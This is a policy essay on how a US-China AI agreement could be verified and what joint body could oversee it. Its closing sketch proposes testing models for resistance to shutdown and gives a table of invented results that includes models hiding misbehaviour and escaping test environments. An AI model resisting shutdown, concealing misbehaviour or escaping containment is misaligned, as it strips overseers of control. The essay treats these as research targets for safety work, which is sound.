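Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But when Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's catalogue, the large sites in it housed only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Images also don't show which company is renting a data centre.

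A state could hide a site underground or inside another kind of building. Power records might reveal it, but the state controls those records, and a steady load of 10 MW could equally come from a paper mill or a bitcoin mine. The state could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

Members could check on each other by tracking AI chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check later that it had reached its declared owner. China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors too, since Huawei's AI chips would otherwise go unrecorded.

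A member could get around such a register by smuggling chips or by using chips that companies sold before it began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify many of the other owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete about 31 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. A register would reveal how much compute each company has, which is commercially sensitive but much less valuable to a rival than a model's weights.

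### Checking what the chips do

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the register and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. They would need to check only a random sample of the chips. If 320 of 32,000 were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Those 320 chips would be enough for a run of 10^24 operations.

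Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Inspectors also need a way to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests this as a precedent but notes that no state has ever used the right. A government would find such a visit especially hard to accept if the building also held military computers.

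Hardware could reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. It would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. A chip could also be designed to block certain tasks, or to stop working unless someone renewed its licence. Its owner would worry that a rival might use the licence to switch it off, just as Pakistan worried about American locks.

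In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and one graduate student did it with a laptop. A state would have far more resources and would physically possess the chips. Makers often cannot repair such flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

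Separate devices beside the chips would be easier to inspect and replace. Some could record samples of the data that chips exchange, and others could measure the chips' power use. A simpler option is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The chips can send text answers to users but cannot exchange the large updates needed to train a model with other groups. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a link of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years to carry the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters. Someone could add a hidden cable, so inspectors would still have to watch the building.

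Hinton argued that no country would let a visitor see everything on its servers. A proof about a training run could avoid this. It would combine a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with a small data centre that both sides build and guard together:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each copy, along with fingerprints of the code and training data.
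2. The verifier later picks a few stretches of the training at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those stretches into the shared data centre, where neither side can read or remove the other's data.
4. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints and repeat the chosen stretches to see whether they produce nearly the same model.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

A dishonest developer might invent a training history that passes the test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this. The proof also doesn't cover a second run that the developer never declared. The verifier can find one only by accounting for all the chips' working time, for example by comparing their power use with the declared tasks. If it can account for 95 per cent of what 32,000 H100s did in 90 days, the missing 5 per cent would be enough for five runs of 10^24 operations. At a larger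 site, the same percentage would be enough for more runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that a single data centre could already complete that many each month.

Nobody has built a shared data centre of this kind, but parts of the method exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. A verifier could use the same technology to confirm that a company is using the model it submitted for testing, with its safeguards in place. The verifier would have to check samples of the model's answers throughout its use, as well as its training history.

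### Asking the people who work there

A secret training run also needs people to carry it out, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be only 18 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because a state can threaten everyone at once or choose only people it trusts.

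An agreement could make reporting safer by giving employees regular private meetings with the verifiers. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Verifiers could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. They would have to ask only about the agreed rules, or the interviews would become a way to collect trade secrets. Today's lie detectors are unreliable. Better ones would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

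The studies disagree about how much an agreement can rely on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could each provide evidence of any kind of violation, though they are unsure how well this would work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based methods too unreliable to carry an agreement alone, but useful alongside other checks. People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical methods. For example, a state that wanted to build a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how.

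### Why checks on chips get weaker

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, which would require 400 H100s instead of 32,000. To keep covering models of the same capability, members would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller sites every year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first, while checks on new chips and declared data centres would hold up for longer.

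A violator can also spread the training over several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 H100s each could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days if the connections between them did not slow the work. Each would draw about 4 MW, too little for satellites to find reliably. In practice the connections would slow the work somewhat, but Scher and Thiergart think a state would readily pay 30 per cent more to avoid detection. A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. Over a full year, about 7,900 H100s would be enough, and they could all fit in one building drawing less than 10 MW.

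A limit on training does not cover what people do with a finished model. They can run more copies of it, or let each copy work longer on a problem, and get more dangerous results without further training. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, inspections of data centres will not find it. Verifiers could monitor the data centres that run large models, but this is more intrusive than monitoring training because it involves users' conversations and companies' internal work. The checks would also have to continue for as long as the models are in use, rather than stop when training ends.

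A ban on research into better algorithms would be even harder to verify. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas need larger tests to show whether they work at the frontier, and those tests are easier to detect. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project.

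The checks can still be useful despite these trends. Whoever has the most compute will usually still train the most capable models, so an agreement limited to frontier models could focus on the largest sites. Verification could give countries time to understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads, though Baker and colleagues don't expect it to prevent that spread permanently.

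### How long would a workable system take to build?

Estimates depend on the method, and the studies assume that governments are making a serious effort.

| What members would build | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Possible at once, with access | Human inspectors are already an option |
| Devices beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install | Perhaps as little as several months |
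| New security features inside chips | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most older chips | Several years |
| Checks on what data centres compute | Years of research for most methods | A few years |

The largest disagreement is about how soon devices beside the chips could be ready. Scher and Thiergart describe one with a tamper-proof case, which has to withstand attempts by the best-equipped states to break into it and has to fit millions of chips. Harack and colleagues think simpler devices could be ready much sooner, but say nobody yet knows how long it would take to install network monitors on a large scale. Baker and colleagues give no date. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect states to be able to get round the devices until much more research and testing has been done.

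The studies also differ on chips that companies already own. Harack and colleagues think the security features in some leading chips could allow a quick start, but according to the other two studies, a capable state would probably defeat them. The Oxford estimate does allow for some unfavourable conditions, though, including efficient training across many small sites, rapid progress in algorithms and sensitive military use of AI.

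More money might shorten the wait for verification tools. Baker and colleagues report that research on one family of tamper-proof devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, less than half the price of 320 H100 chips. Amodo (2026) called for government support for such tools in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that they could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. Even with a working device, members would still have to agree on who may inspect it and what happens when it detects a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement.

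In September 2026 Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months. An agreement made in that time would have to rely mainly on satellites, chip records, inspectors and staff. Its limit would have to be high enough that breaking it would require a large site. Governments could start preparing for inspections before they agree on any limit. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so they can let foreign inspectors in later.

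## What form could a body with both sides in it take?

An inspectorate would need the checks on chips and data centres that researchers are still developing, but a common body could take other forms that need few of them or none. Most of the options now under discussion go back to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The eleven researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four models:

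- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what they know about opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and possibly check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers in one place, with computing power and access to companies' models.

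Two of these now exist in part. The UN's scientific panel does much of what the Commission would have done, and WAICO has adopted the aim of wider access. Nobody has built the other two. The list doesn't include a network of national institutes because the first AI safety institutes appeared only that November.

The table leaves out the Collaborative, which is mainly about access. It also separates inspection from standard-setting and adds the network. It gives one workable version of each form, based largely on older organisations.

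| Form | Task | How it would decide | Who would pay | How it would treat secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Review the evidence on risks | Scientists agree on the text | Governments, voluntarily | Use published work only |
| Standards and certification body | Write minimum rules and check that countries enforce them | Two-thirds vote | Members, in fixed shares | See laws and audit reports, not models |
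| Joint laboratory | Do safety research in one place | Majority vote, one vote per member | Members, by national income | Publish results and isolate any closed models |
| Inspectorate | Check that members respect agreed limits | Majority of a board, without vetoes | Members, in fixed shares | Bind inspectors to confidentiality |
| Network of institutes | Exchange research done at home | Consensus on the agenda | Each member for its own institute, plus a small office | Leave them at home |

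### A scientific panel and the word "discernible"

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists do no research for it, and most work unpaid. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues. Governments can change the wording of the summary, but only in ways that fit the scientists' full report.

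At a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding that people were changing the climate. Delegates considered many adjectives for the human influence before the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The word was weak, but oil exporters had accepted it, which made the finding hard to dismiss. Two years later governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding cuts in emissions. The panel could not make anyone carry out the cuts, and global emissions kept rising. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel.

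A panel would require the fewest concessions from both powers. Washington would have to tolerate a report on dangers that its president dismisses, and Beijing would have to tolerate findings about Chinese models. Evidence is harder to get than in climate science, because only the companies can study their unreleased models, whereas anyone can measure the air. Ho and colleagues warned that AI has no long-established science of risk to protect experts from political pressure, and suggested that a less formal panel might work faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to being the work of such a panel. Its senior advisers include Hinton as well as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. So scientists from both sides already review evidence together, but this kind of panel does not develop the methods Hinton wants.

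### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose an International AI Organization that would judge countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would certify that the country's rules met a common minimum and that it enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A few major states could start the organisation, and the threat of losing trade would lead others to join. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt.

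One proposed model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal. Fifty-two countries signed its founding convention in 1944. Its Council, which now has 36 members, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that does not follow a standard must tell the others. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground airlines, but national regulators can act on its standards. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding US routes until 2023.

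The Soviet Union did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) until 1970, two years after its airline began flying to New York. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO investigated, and both sides stayed in the organization because both wanted their planes to land abroad. In 1984 its members, including the Soviet Union, adopted an amendment against the use of weapons on civil aircraft in flight.

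Officials can refuse to let a plane land, but they have no similar control over an open-weight model. An import ban might also be too severe to use. Developers now use AI to write software for so many products that a ban on Chinese or American goods containing such software could stop a large part of world trade. Standards also take years to negotiate, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that a frontier model can be outdated within a year.

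Washington would need binding rules for its developers before it could join. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's September essay. Beijing would have to let foreign auditors judge how its regulators treat Chinese companies, and accept a common rule on open weights.

### A laboratory that both sides run

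Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project partly on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, partly to rebuild scientific cooperation after the war. In a China Daily column, *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*, Dzodin (2025) guessed that Premier Li Qiang's government had CERN in mind when it proposed a global AI organisation. CERN's members try to agree, and Dzodin writes that they govern it by consensus, but each has one vote and a simple majority can settle most questions.

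CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. This helped it work with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 1967 it agreed to supply equipment for a Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, soon to be the most powerful in the world, and in return its physicists could do experiments there. In November 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire, but it kept a separate agreement with an international institute near Moscow.

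Particle physics has few commercial secrets, and governments pay for nearly all of it. CERN's entire annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) would buy 50,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Completing a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days would take more than three times as many. A safety laboratory could do useful work with far fewer chips, but it would depend on companies for access to the best models.

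The laboratory's staff might copy those models or learn how to build them. Ho and colleagues suggest separating teams and limiting what each team can see. Researchers could run evaluations through a company's ordinary interface and study the internal workings of older models, which are less sensitive. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, so some researchers might hold posts at both.

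The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) covers a much more ambitious plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Even the modest version would require Washington to let Chinese scientists work beside American models, and Beijing to send some of its best researchers abroad. The consortium would require both countries to close their companies' most valuable projects.

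### Inspectors, and a treaty without them

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency at the United Nations in December 1953. The Soviet Union at first wanted a ban on nuclear weapons instead, but both countries were founding members when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. They put it in Vienna, the capital of neutral Austria. Its board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

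Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material and compare it with what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had regularly visited. Members then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors see more places and take samples from the surroundings. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. The agency reported this, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

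The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the IAEA partly because it mostly inspected other countries. The recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would be of little use unless it inspected the United States and China. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent, because it let American inspectors live near a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors live near one in Utah. Those plants made weapons for governments, but AI data centres belong mostly to companies. The United States and China would therefore need laws that require private owners to admit inspectors, including some from the rival country.

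The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the programme in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Members spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

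This history is a warning more for limits on AI training than for shared safety research, where governments have less reason to cheat. Amodei told the United Nations in September 2026 that countries should begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Every country could sign such a ban, but nearly all have already renounced biological weapons. A second promise without checks would be useful mainly if it obliged governments to regulate their AI companies.

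### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several researchers still prefer the nuclear model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes national rules that depend on how much compute a model uses, an inspection agency, an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. China could join the agency and the chip agreement but not the partnership, so it would have to accept limits while its rivals developed frontier AI together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 plan by Robinson, who wants immediate talks between the United States and China and a first version of a UN agency by 2028.

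*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that such plans rely on technical checks that are not ready. The critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and many would rather combine features of several organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes one such hybrid, a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, as well as their developers. The institutes could pause development if the risk was too high.

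The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the most detailed plan with both Chinese and Western contributors. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and the state think tank CAICT. It proposes a platform under the UN General Assembly that would begin with coordination and standards and could gain oversight powers through later conventions. In an emergency, countries might jointly suspend a risky experiment or stop the use of a model. These are strong powers to propose in a document with so many Chinese contributors, though it does not commit their government. Its choice of precedents for handling runaway AI is less convincing, because alongside the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, it offers the Biological Weapons Convention,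 which has none, as a model of transparency.

AI companies have made their own proposals. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis suggested an American-led standards body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry down (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which polices them under government supervision. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), the industry would pay for the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. Sam Altman and Amodei also wanted a single body under American leadership, but Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release (Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

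Such a body would have the money and expertise that governments often lack, but it might also protect the companies that paid for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called a later plan by Amodei "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only big companies can afford to follow. China is very unlikely to join an organisation under American supervision, but the body could represent the United States in an international one.

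By September, Altman and Amodei were asking for common global standards and incident reporting as well. On 30 November both published new plans, which VandeHei and Allen summarise. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of safeguards before AI crosses each threshold. Amodei wants a legally required pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Neither plan would work internationally without a way to bind Chinese companies too.

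On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). China, the United States, India and the EU all belong to the G20, so the compact could give a new body its mandate. But at the UN in September, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for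 governments*).

### The palace outside Vienna

Hinton's network could start without a treaty, and this too has a Cold War precedent. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's administration began to explore a joint research institute with Moscow. In 1972 scientific academies and similar bodies from twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Because governments did not sign the charter, East and West Germany could both take part before they had diplomatic relations. Austria provided a palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. The first director, Howard Raiffa, was American, and the council's chairman, Jermen Gvishiani, was a Soviet official. The two superpowers paid equal shares, the largest of any member.

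The institute's researchers worked on energy, water and pollution. European governments later used its model of acid rain to divide up cuts in sulphur emissions. In 1982 the Reagan administration stopped funding the institute, partly because it suspected that Western technology was leaking to the East. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the American seat and raised money for it, so American scientists could keep taking part.

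IIASA worked because its subjects were useful to both sides and had little to do with weapons, and because a country could stay involved even if its government withdrew. AI safety is closer to military and commercial secrets than those subjects were. A network would reduce that problem by letting each country keep its models within its borders, but scientists would lose the daily contact that helped their counterparts at IIASA in Laxenburg trust one another.

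A network of national institutes also suits AI because companies control the technology, and each institute can deal with the companies in its own country. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Britain's institute has had better access to unreleased models than any other independent body. For a network to include both sides, Washington would have to let its institute work regularly with a Chinese one, and Beijing would have to name one institution as its member and let it publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models.

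### A minimal version of Hinton's network

Hinton addressed his call to universities and companies as well as governments, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*. The sketch below fills in details he left open.

Seven members would be enough to start: the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, which belongs to both WAICO and the existing network of AI safety institutes. Each would send its institute or the nearest equivalent. If a government refused, a university or academy could take the seat, as the American Academy did. Companies could contribute results through their national institute but would have no vote.

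An office of ten people might cost $2 million a year, and meetings and shared computing another $3 million. If the United States and China each paid $1.5 million, the other five members would owe $400,000 each. These are rough figures, and nearly all of the members' spending would go to research at home.

As host, the UN would give the network the widest legitimacy, but Washington would probably reject it. Singapore has more experience with AI safety. More than 100 researchers met there in April 2025 to draft *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. But it belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, and American exporters need licences to send it advanced chips. Switzerland seems the safest choice for the office. Geneva hosts CERN and many UN agencies, and American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks there. The scientists could still hold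 their yearly meeting in Singapore.

**First-year tasks.** The network should begin with work that tests whether sharing is useful:

1. In the first three months, members choose two open-weight models, one Chinese and one Western, and agree on a test for resistance to being shut down.
2. Over the next six months, each institute tries at least one training method for reducing that resistance, and another institute repeats the experiment on the other model.
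3. In the last three months, they publish the results together, including the failures, and decide what to study next.

If a method worked on one model and failed on the other, members would learn early that they could not simply borrow each other's solutions.

**Publication rule.** Hinton said in Shanghai that techniques for making AI safe and techniques for making it more capable "may be moderately independent" (Shanghai government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025)). "Moderately" implies some overlap, so the network needs a rule for results that improve both safety and capability. Each institute could publish all its results within 60 days, except when a method raised a model's scores on ordinary tests by more than 2 points or the details would help someone carry out an attack. The results in this table are made up to illustrate the rule.

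| Result | Change in ordinary test scores | What the institute publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A method cuts resistance to shutdown from 12 to 3 per cent of trials | +0.5 points | Everything |
| Another method cuts it to 2 per cent | +6 points | The test and the finding, but not the method |
| A method teaches the model to hide its misbehaviour | None | Everything, as a warning |
| A model finds a way out of its test environment | None | A warning at once, details after the repair |

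A government could still release the second method if it thought the extra safety was worth the lost advantage. Each institute would report once a year how many results it had held back, so that others could see whether withholding was becoming routine. Publishing openly, instead of only to members, would also avoid some legal trouble, because American export controls generally do not apply to research that anyone can read.

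**When relations break down.** A member could suspend its participation at any time, but it would have paid its share a year in advance, so the office could keep running. The others would continue their experiments, and the absent member could still read what they published. The members would have no joint building or shared store of secrets to fight over. Warnings about dangerous incidents matter most when governments have stopped talking, so they should still go to every member, including one that had suspended its participation.
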